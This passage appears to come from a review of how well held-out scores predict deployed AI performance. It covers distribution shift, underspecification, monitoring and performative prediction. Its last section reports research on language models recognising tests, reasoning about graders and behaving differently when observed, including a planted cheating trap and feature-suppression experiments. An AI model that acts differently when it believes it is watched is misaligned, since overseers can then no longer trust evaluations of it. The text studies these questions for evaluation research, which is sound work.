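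- **Tissue slides.** The task is to detect tumours, and the new slides come from another hospital. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the old slides, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, no better than tossing a coin, to 95%.

The differences on the tissue slides remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. They also found no clean linear trend for CIFAR-10 images with random noise, although noise sounds like a milder change than fog.

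*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, together with *nuisance features* (details of the input that have no bearing on the right answer), can be enough to make accuracy on old and new data negatively correlated. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier must have a high error rate on new data.

Where a line exists, it is more useful for choosing between models than for predicting a model's accuracy. A hospital that only wants the better of two X-ray readers can pick the one with the higher old score without knowing $u$ and $v$, as long as $u$ is positive. A hospital that will buy a reader only if it is at least 85% accurate has to estimate $u$ and $v$ by labeling some new images. After testing a few models on those images, it could predict the accuracy of other models from their old scores alone, but it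 would first have to find out whether its own shift behaves like the satellite images or like the tissue slides.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies cases like the tissue slides, in which models with the same held-out score perform differently on other data. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The one the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

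Suppose that a developer trains the X-ray reader twice with different seeds, and both versions are right on 90% of the test images. The first is right on only 40% of the portable-scanner images, as before, so its accuracy in deployment is 85%. The second is right on 90% of those images too, so its accuracy in deployment is still 90%. The developer can't tell from the held-out scores that the second version is better, so if the developer keeps only one, which version the hospital gets depends on luck.

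D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. In one study they cite, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around the suspicious ones. The ink helped predict the labels, so any model that made the best use of the data would have used it, and retraining with a new seed would not have fixed the problem. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that relies on the right features scores just as well as one that doesn't.

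To tell the two failures apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices and ran *stress tests* on them. Some stress tests compare accuracy between subgroups, some use data with a deliberate shift, and others change a single input and check whether the output changes as it should. If the training data are at fault, all the models should fail in the same way. If the problem is underspecified, the models' results should vary much more on the stress tests than on the held-out data. The researchers found this variation in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

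Underspecification does not weaken the statistical guarantee for a held-out score. If deployment cases came from the test distribution, both X-ray models would be right 90% of the time and the hospital could use either. Underspecification therefore matters for average accuracy only when deployment cases come from a different distribution. In that case, two models with the same score may need different corrections.

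*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on other data. It concludes that, without further assumptions, held-out validation is not a reliable way to choose a model for new data. It adds that a high score on one new data set is no guarantee either, because an underspecified model may have done well there by accident.

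### Evaluation as forecasting

Benchmarks for language models usually pool questions from many years into one score. Thomas and colleagues tested how well such scores predict accuracy on later data. They used 12 data sets of dated items, including US patents from 2006 to 2024, citations in court decisions, and questions about news articles. They tested 13 open models from four families, then ran six of them again with a setting that makes the model reason at length before it answers.

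For each model and data set, the score from one year was used to predict the score in a later year. The prediction errors grew with each additional year between the two scores, from a gap of one year to the longest gap of eight. With monthly scores, the errors also grew gradually over gaps of up to 48 months. The largest errors grew the most, and the error that one prediction in ten exceeds rose by 2.5 points over those 48 months.

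Models do not always do worse on newer data. As the test data got newer, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at matching scientific papers with their citations but better at answering questions about the news. On both tasks, the most recent year's score best predicted the next year's.

Web text also changes over the years. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models, each on text from a single year, and measured how well they predicted text from other years. Predictions worsened as the gap between the years grew, and they worsened more when the training text was older than the test text. Developers always face this second case when they deploy a model on new text, because they can only train on text that already exists.

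Thomas and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting a model's next score from its earlier ones. The two simplest methods are averaging the scores from all earlier periods, as a pooled benchmark does, and using only the latest score. *Exponential smoothing* averages earlier scores but gives progressively less weight to older ones. Chronos-2 is a large model that other researchers built to forecast series of numbers. The table gives each method's average error in points.

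| Method | Predicting the next year | Predicting the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest period alone instead of the pooled average reduced the average error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. If accuracy did not depend on the date, the pooled average should have predicted better, because it uses the most data. Its larger error is therefore evidence that the distribution differs between years.

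The improvement was larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems. Thomas and colleagues used published results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Predictions from the pooled average were off by 15.5 points, and predictions from the latest month by 8.5, a reduction of 45.1%. Some of this reduction may have come from models seeing the older problems in training, which would inflate their early scores and make the pooled average a worse predictor. But when they used only months after each model's training data ended, both to make the predictions and to test them, the reduction was still 39.0%.

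Pooling can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a task of sorting research papers by subject, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was the best of the 19 models in 10 of 11 years. The pooled average picked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B every time, because it still gave weight to early years in which Llama had been ahead. For yearly choices, the methods that took account of time roughly halved the number of serious mistakes (choices more than two points worse than the best model).

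More accurate predictions can still lead to worse choices. For monthly data, using the latest month gave smaller errors than using the pooled average but picked the best model less often, because much of the error is common to all the models. If next month's questions are unusually hard, a forecast may be five points too high for every model and still rank them correctly. When Thomas and colleagues removed this common error, the latest month's advantage over the pooled average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%.

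A forecaster doesn't need the no-shift assumption but does need one about how performance changes over time. Suppose the X-ray reader's accuracy on images from four successive years was 94%, 92%, 90% and 88%. From the same data, someone who assumes the years differ only by chance predicts 91% for the fifth, someone who assumes the fifth year will be like the fourth predicts 88%, and someone who expects the decline to continue predicts 86%. If the hospital then replaces its scanners and accuracy drops to 75%, all three are wrong by more than ten percentage points.

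This still improves on a pooled score, because the evaluator can check the new assumption against the past. The evaluator can make a forecast using only the data available at the end of each earlier year, then compare it with what happened. These checks show which method would have worked so far. Using that method for the coming year also assumes that the coming year will follow from the past as earlier years did.

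The figures from the 12 data sets have two more limitations. The target was always the next slice of the same data set, with the same task and scoring, so the errors do not include any difference between a test task, such as classifying patents, and what users do with the model. Most of the target years also came before the models existed, so their developers could have trained on text from those years. The strict version of the LiveCodeBench test avoids this second problem, but it covers only programming.

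### Different users and different settings

New data can come from different users or places as well as a different time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Seegmiller and Preum further trained three small open models on requests from one period, user group or place, and then tested them on requests from another. For comparison, they trained a copy of each model in the same way on requests like those in the test. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which of the two copies gave the better answer.

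Across 192 such comparisons, the model with the unfamiliar users lost to its better-prepared rival 73% of the time on average. This figure is how often it lost, not how much its accuracy fell. When the requests came from a later period, it lost 44% of the time and won 37%. When they came from a different group of users or a different place, it lost almost 90% of the time and won no more than 2%.

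The size of the shift in the requests predicted these results poorly. On a measure called MAUVE, where 1 means that two sets of texts are practically indistinguishable, the average was 0.54 between periods and 0.61 between user groups. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, yet defeats were twice as common between user groups. The study's design may partly explain this, because the rival for a later period also trained on the earlier months, which made the two models more similar. The study shows how much training on requests from the right users helps. It doesn't compare a held-out score with a deployment score, so it can't show how far off the held-out score would have been.

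A score can also mislead when the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) vary only how the model runs. One setting is *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answer. Another is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Companies often change these settings to reduce costs without retraining the model.

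The study concerns *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer with, say, 90% probability. The evaluator runs the model on held-out questions to find the threshold that achieves this. Suppose the set must include every answer with a probability of at least 10%. For one question, the model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so all three are in the set. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives about 91%, 7% and 2%. Now only the first answer is in the set, so the set misses the right answer if it was the second.

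Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with 12 combinations of temperature and quantization. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, sets with a target of 90% contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings had not changed since the threshold was chosen. For one low-temperature deployment setting, sets using thresholds from the other 11 combinations contained the right answer 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect was much smaller on some other tests, and it varied so much between models that no simple rule predicted it. The accuracy of the model's top-ranked answer may change much less than these figures. In the example above, the top-ranked answer is the same at both temperatures.

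Thresholds that are safe for every listed combination of settings restored the target 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but they made the prediction sets larger. The evaluator also has to know which combinations to list.

In these experiments, the no-shift assumption is true because the questions and the right answers have the same distribution throughout. The score is misleading because the deployed system is not the one the evaluator tested, so even a perfect match between test and deployment cases would not be enough.

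Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this into a general argument about *alignment*, which is roughly whether a system behaves as people want it to. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and $C$ is the context, including who the users are and who supervises the system. Suppose that one clinic passes questions about drugs straight to a model, while another makes the same model ask about allergies and other medicines first. The two systems behave differently, and no test of $M$ alone can distinguish them.

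In an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, raters scored 180 conversations, partly on how well the system helped users check its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding instructions to provide this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 with or without them. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of the instructions on one model and add it to another model's score. The researchers also found that none of 16 well-known benchmarks scored this kind of help.

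In reply to the objection that companies already measure their deployed systems directly, Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies mostly record things like clicks and completed tasks, which may reveal little about whether users can check what they are told. The argument from $B = f(M, S, C)$ correctly shows that any conclusion about deployment needs some assumption about $S$ and $C$. It does not show that the assumption is usually false, so it shows less than the paper's title may suggest. A developer could test the whole system, including its instructions and tools, and deploy it unchanged. Only $C$ would then remain uncertain, and that is mostly the old question of whether the users resemble the test cases.

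### From ten hospitals to the eleventh

Suppose a developer has tried the X-ray reader in ten hospitals, and its accuracy was never more than four points below the held-out score. How much can the developer infer from this about its accuracy in an eleventh hospital?

If all eleven hospitals are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest drop. The chance that the eleventh does worse than all the others is then at most 1 in 11, so the developer can be about 91% confident that the drop there will be no more than four points. This does not assume that the hospitals see the same kinds of patients. But the sample size is ten hospitals, however many X-rays each one labelled. To be 99% confident in the same way, the developer would need records from 99 hospitals.

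The assumption is now that hospitals, rather than cases, are exchangeable. This is often more believable, but it can easily be wrong. The first ten hospitals to try a new system are probably not a random selection, since they need digital archives and staff with time to label images. If those ten all treat adults and the eleventh treats children, the 91% figure does not apply to the eleventh. The published studies have a similar bias, because researchers can only study a shift if they can get comparable labels on both sides of it.

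## Can a harmful shift be detected once the system is in use?

A hospital that uses the X-ray reader eventually learns many of the diagnoses. It can then count the reader's mistakes instead of guessing at them from the images. This count will reflect every kind of shift, including concept shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should depend on such a count. An alarm triggered by any change in the data also goes off when the change is harmless, and the hospital may then retrain or withdraw a model that works.

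### Setting the alarm

The hospital first chooses $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, the rise in the error rate that it will tolerate, say two percentage points. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas then compares two numbers. $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate under the test distribution, computed once from the held-out test set. $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate over the first $t$ deployment cases, updated as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

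$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The hospital checks $L_t$ repeatedly, and with an ordinary confidence bound, each check would add to the chance of a false alarm. $L_t$ is therefore a *time-uniform* bound, which means its probability of ever exceeding the true average is at most a chosen $\delta_T$. The probability that $U$ is below the true test error is at most $\delta_S$. If neither bound fails, and the average error rate has never risen by more than the hospital tolerates, then $L_t$ is at most the true average, which is at most the true test error plus $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, which is at most $U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, so the alarm stays off. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however long the hospital keeps watching.

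This strong guarantee requires only that the cases be independent and that the loss stay within fixed limits, as a count of errors does. The deployment distribution may change in any way and keep changing. However, the alarm is slower as a result. In one of the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a test set of 1,000 items put $U$ about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and they tolerated a rise of five points. With those figures and a measured error rate of 10%, the alarm would go off only once $L_t$ passed 17.5%.

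They also ran the method, with a tolerance of ten points, on MNIST digits that were blurred, scribbled on or moved sideways. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

Because $L_t$ concerns the average since release, a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the reader errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and on 20% from then on, the average takes another 2,500 cases to reach 12%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead, using a gambler like the one described earlier, who starts with 1 unit and now bets that the error rate is above some limit $r$. With $Z_i$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, his wealth after $t$ cases is

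$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - r)\bigr),$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier cases. As before, an alarm at 20 units keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

Suppose that $r$ is 10% and the stake is always 1. Each error multiplies his wealth by 1.9 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.9, so he has no expected profit when the error rate is 10%. If the error rate is 20% from the start, he typically reaches 20 units after about 70 cases. If the rate is 10% for the first 100 cases and then doubles, he typically loses about 95% of his money before the change and needs about 140 cases after it to reach 20 units. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by adjusting the stakes to recent results.

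### From labelled cases to elapsed time

A small rise in the error rate takes many more cases to detect. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise from 10% to 12% by looking once, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. If it knows the 10% exactly, the number of labelled cases it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} + 0.842\sqrt{0.12 \times 0.88}}{0.12 - 0.10}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}470,$$

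or about 1,500. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that cut off 5% and 20% of a normal distribution. If the 10% is itself an estimate from 10,000 test items, the number rises to about 1,700. The gambler needs about 1,400 cases on average for the same rise, but only if he happens to choose the best stake for it, about 0.22. With a stake of 1 he would lose money even though the error rate had gone up.

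How long it takes to collect these cases depends on the application. The table uses the formula with a known baseline to compare a hospital group that gets 500 labels a day with a rare-disease clinic that gets five a week.

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases | At 500 a day | At five a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 1,470 | 3 days | 5.6 years |
| 10% to 15% | 250 | half a day | 50 weeks |
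| 10% to 20% | 70 | a few hours | 14 weeks |

The clinic will probably replace the model before it can detect the smallest of these rises. It could pool its cases with other clinics', but a problem at only one clinic might not show up in the pooled error rate. The hospital group has plenty of cases, but three days' worth may all come from the same flu outbreak. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a monitor whose expected detection delay also shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

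### Monitoring with few labels or none

Many organisations monitor the inputs instead of waiting for labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that the usual measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Several recent methods instead try to estimate the model's errors with fewer labels.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from a second model. Suppose the second model labels 10,000 new X-rays, and the deployed model's error rate by those labels is 8%. Radiologists label another 200, on which the deployed model's error rate is 13% by their labels and 9% by the second model's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by four percentage points, and the corrected estimate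 is 12%. Errors in the second model's labels make this estimate noisier but don't bias it. However, the method needs some true labels in every round, and, as with any prediction-powered estimate, a biased choice of cases to label would bias the correction.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, propose a way to detect harmful shifts without deployment labels. They train a second model to predict where the original model errs, set a threshold so that most of the cases it flags are real errors, and then track the share of deployment cases above the threshold. Their limit on false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases are no more common in deployment than in the original data. They don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. In a test on US census data, they fitted models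 to one state in 2014 and used them to predict incomes in other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

Models with equal test scores can behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification, and their disagreement can warn of a harmful shift. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample many variants of a model that are meant to fit the training data about equally well, and raise an alarm if some variant disagrees with the deployed model unusually often on new inputs. Using 50 images at a time, they detected the shift to another hospital's tissue slides 99% of the time and the shift to the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set 74% of the time. The method raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where performance had barely fallen. Their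 theory covers two-class classification and assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct labels has not changed, which excludes concept shift.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a small demonstration of this limit with about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring without labels detected every simulated shift that changed the inputs, but none of the concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged.

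A more promising use of label-free estimates may be to decide when to collect labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how accuracy changes during a gradual shift and uses the uncertainty of that estimate to guide which examples to label. The method depends on the shift being gradual, so an abrupt change, such as a new scanner installed overnight, is harder to handle.

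### Late labels and missing ones

Customers report card fraud within days or weeks, but clinical outcomes can take months or years to become known. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for late labels, and their limit on false alarms still holds, but the alarm concerns patients seen long before. If diagnoses take six months, the hospital group with 500 cases a day needs six months and three days to detect the rise to 12%. By then it will have used the reader on about 90,000 more patients.

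*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a system with 300 cases a day and a detector that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5%. When labels were available immediately, the detector went off soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not go off before the simulation ended. The paper recommends simulating shifts before release instead, though this only helps with shifts that someone thinks to simulate.

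The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. A biopsy can confirm a tumour within a week, while it may take a year without symptoms to confirm that a patient was healthy. If the reader does worse on diseased patients, its early results will look bad even without a shift. The hospital can avoid this by waiting until it has nearly all the labels for a given month, but this lengthens the delay.

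Some labels never arrive because the system's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. Of 10,000 applicants, it approves 6,000, of whom 300 fail to repay. The bank can't observe whether the 4,000 rejected applicants would have repaid. The model's error rate could be anywhere from 3% (300 mistakes), if none of them would have repaid, to 43% (4,300 mistakes), if all of them would have. The bank therefore can't tell from its repayment records whether the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid has changed.

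The bank could approve a few rejected applicants at random. Suppose it picks 40 of the 4,000 and 10 of them repay. It can then estimate that about 1,000 of the rejected applicants would have repaid, which puts the error rate at about 13%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. However, the bank has to make a risky loan to get each label. A hospital that confirms diagnoses only for patients the reader flagged can get the missing labels more easily, by following up a random sample of the other patients.

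### When a prediction changes the outcome

Deployment can also cause the shift. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people do and so invalidate itself. *Performative prediction* is prediction that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a model. If $D(f)$ is the distribution that results from deploying model $f$, the relevant error is the *performative risk*,

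$$\mathrm{PR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(f)}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, for example. A test set collected before deployment comes from a different distribution unless the model has no influence.

A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers respond to it. Suppose that when an app predicts a journey of $m$ minutes over a bridge, enough drivers change their plans that the journey takes $60 - m/2$ minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes attracts drivers, and the journey takes 50. A forecast of 50 deters them, and it takes 35. Only a forecast of 40 is correct. Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that such a forecast exists in principle if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. But you could not find it from records of the bridge made before the app was in use.

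Medical predictions are often meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors save 40 of them, so only 20 deteriorate. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will count 20% of the flags as correct, compared with 60% without treatment, and may raise an alarm even though the drop is due to successful treatment. Flags can also seem more accurate than they are if flagged patients get more tests and therefore more diagnoses. To separate the model's accuracy from its effects, the hospital would need to know what happens to similar patients without the flags, but withholding the flags may be unethical.

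### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that makes patient-record software, developed a widely used model to warn hospitals of sepsis. Studies of the model usually report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

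Epic reported an AUROC confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

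Three sites were too few to rule out worse performance at another hospital. Even if the next hospital were exchangeable with them, there could be a 1 in 4 chance that the model would do worse there than at all three. Differences between patients probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Researchers define sepsis in different ways, and some score each patient's highest warning while others score every prediction. Doctors who acted on the warnings may also have changed some outcomes.

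Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version had fixed coefficients, whereas the second is trained locally. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results look much better than the first version's, though performance still varied a lot between institutions. Few of the flagged patients had sepsis, so most of the warnings would have burdened staff. The study advises hospitals to validate the model on their own patients. This is still necessary after local training, because later patients may differ from those in the training data.

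### A year without an alarm

If the monitor raises an alarm, the hospital should first rule out a changed setting in the system, which can also raise the error rate. If no setting has changed, the alarm is good evidence that the no-shift assumption was false for the monitored cases.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. The rare-disease clinic could go for years without one just because it has so few labels. The distribution can also change while the error rate stays the same, if the reader gets worse on some patients and better on others.

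Timans and colleagues show how a monitor can provide positive evidence that the error rate is low. The gambler reverses his bets, so he profits when errors are rarer than the limit $r$. If he reaches 20 units and the cases all come from one fixed distribution, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $r$, and can rely on that indefinitely. They point out that this assurance about future cases does not hold if the distribution may change.

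Suppose the reader's error rate was 10% throughout last year, and the hospital opens a children's ward in January. The hospital cannot tell from last year's labels how often the reader will err on children. It can learn this from January's diagnoses, but only after it has used the reader on some children.

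## What changes when the model can tell a test from real use?

When a hospital opens a children's ward, the model that reads its X-rays receives new kinds of images, but it still processes any given image the same way. The hospital can add some children's X-rays to the test set and count the errors. This approach may not work for a language model. Suppose a company wants to know whether an assistant will delete files that its instructions protect, so it writes 10,000 practice tasks and looks for deletions. If the assistant is more careful in tasks that look like tests, testing changes the behaviour that the company wants to measure.

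Suppose the assistant deletes protected files in 1% of the tasks that look real to it, and never in tasks that look like tests. If 99% of the practice tasks and 5% of the real ones look like tests, the company measures a deletion rate of 0.01%, while the rate in deployment is 0.95%, 95 times as high. If the company knew which tasks looked real to the assistant, it could correct the estimate by reweighting, as with covariate shift. But only about 100 of the 10,000 practice tasks would look real, and the company could expect only one deletion among them.

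### Measuring evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test as a test. The most direct way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to nine of the most capable models of the time, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The AUROC for ranking test transcripts above real ones reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model works through a task with tools. The best model did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

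Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 models, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. But the scores depend on the questions used, because questions that bring out the ability in one model can work badly on another. They also depended on which model had written the answers in the real conversations. Every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, so a detector may be reacting partly to writing style.

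A model might recognise a test when asked but never mention it otherwise. Two other measures therefore use the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. One counts how often the model writes there, unprompted, that it is being tested. The other counts instances of *metagaming*, which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will score the answer.

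In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used all three measures on GPT-5.2. The model produced every transcript and, in separate calls, judged them. The tests included programming tasks, competition mathematics, and alignment tests for scheming or cheating.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
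| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that it is a test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in production came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, so some were close to correct. In a deployment simulation, where GPT-5.2 wrote new answers to conversations recorded from its own deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

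Developers now report such figures in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. In June 2026 it described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and the awareness as "not always verbalized". The trade publication Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests and judges, so they don't show a trend.

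Counting only a model's statements that it is being tested probably misses many cases in which it is aware of the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of conversational turns, the model's internal activity suggested awareness that did not appear in its output. In 0.8% of turns, only the output showed awareness.

### The detector as a two-sample test

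The GPT-5.2 detector works as a domain classifier, the model that tells test images from deployment images. Given equal numbers of test and production transcripts, it would be right about 97% of the time. The gap between the rates at which it flags the two kinds shows that the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93, compared with 0.10 in the portable-scanner example. Twenty transcripts of each kind would usually be enough to reject the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. Since the same model wrote the responses in both, the difference must come from what the model received, so the no-shift assumption is false for these tests.

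A mathematics competition obviously differs from ordinary chat, and developers often choose unusual test cases on purpose. The more worrying finding is that the model being tested can also detect the difference. A statistical test can show that test and deployment inputs differ, but not whether the model acts on that difference or in which direction.

If the detector had failed, that would not have confirmed the assumption. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam stated awareness of being tested about as often on all but one of the safety tests as it did on deployment prompts. The report calls this comparison a useful diagnostic, but adds that a lack of stated awareness is not itself evidence that a model is unaware.

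Li and colleagues argue that asking a model directly whether it is being tested is a stricter check, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one spontaneously. This seems right, but only if the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested, and the evaluator asks the right questions. In their experiments, using a fixed set of questions lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. A later model may also notice something that today's detector misses. Even if a perfect detector had only 50% accuracy, that would show only that the test and deployment transcripts match, and the right answers in the two settings could still differ.

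### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test without acting differently, and the evidence on how often it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that suggest small effects. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a compliance gap, which is a difference in how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be under observation and when it doesn't. They found a gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

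*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the framing of harmful requests while keeping the requests themselves the same. Across 35 open models, average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt insisted that the situation was real. Framing therefore affected compliance, but the experiment doesn't show that models behave better in tests than in real use. Announcing a test is also different from letting a model notice one. Across the study's experiments, measures of detection, behaviour and internal representation were only weakly related, with one significant correlation out of 15.

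Interventions on the model give more direct evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work on tests for covert actions, in which removing explicit reasoning about the test could make such actions more common. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then stated much less often that it was in a test, and it misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognising the test had been holding back the misbehaviour. But suppressing these features may also have increased misbehaviour by making the model less wary of things that deserve suspicion.

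Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if complying seems to have no real consequences. An evaluator who finds high test awareness therefore can't assume that the test score makes the model look better than it is in real use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the tests to be reliable.

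A dispute about GPT-6 Astra shows that a good result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI gave the model hard security problems and planted an easy way to cheat. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra never tried to cheat, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did in most runs. It adds that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Astra may be better behaved than Sol, or better at spotting a trap. In a revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and asks readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on awareness.

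### Policies that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns this difficulty into a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each response $a$, given the conversation so far and any cues $z$ about whether the situation is a test. The theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that respond to the cues.
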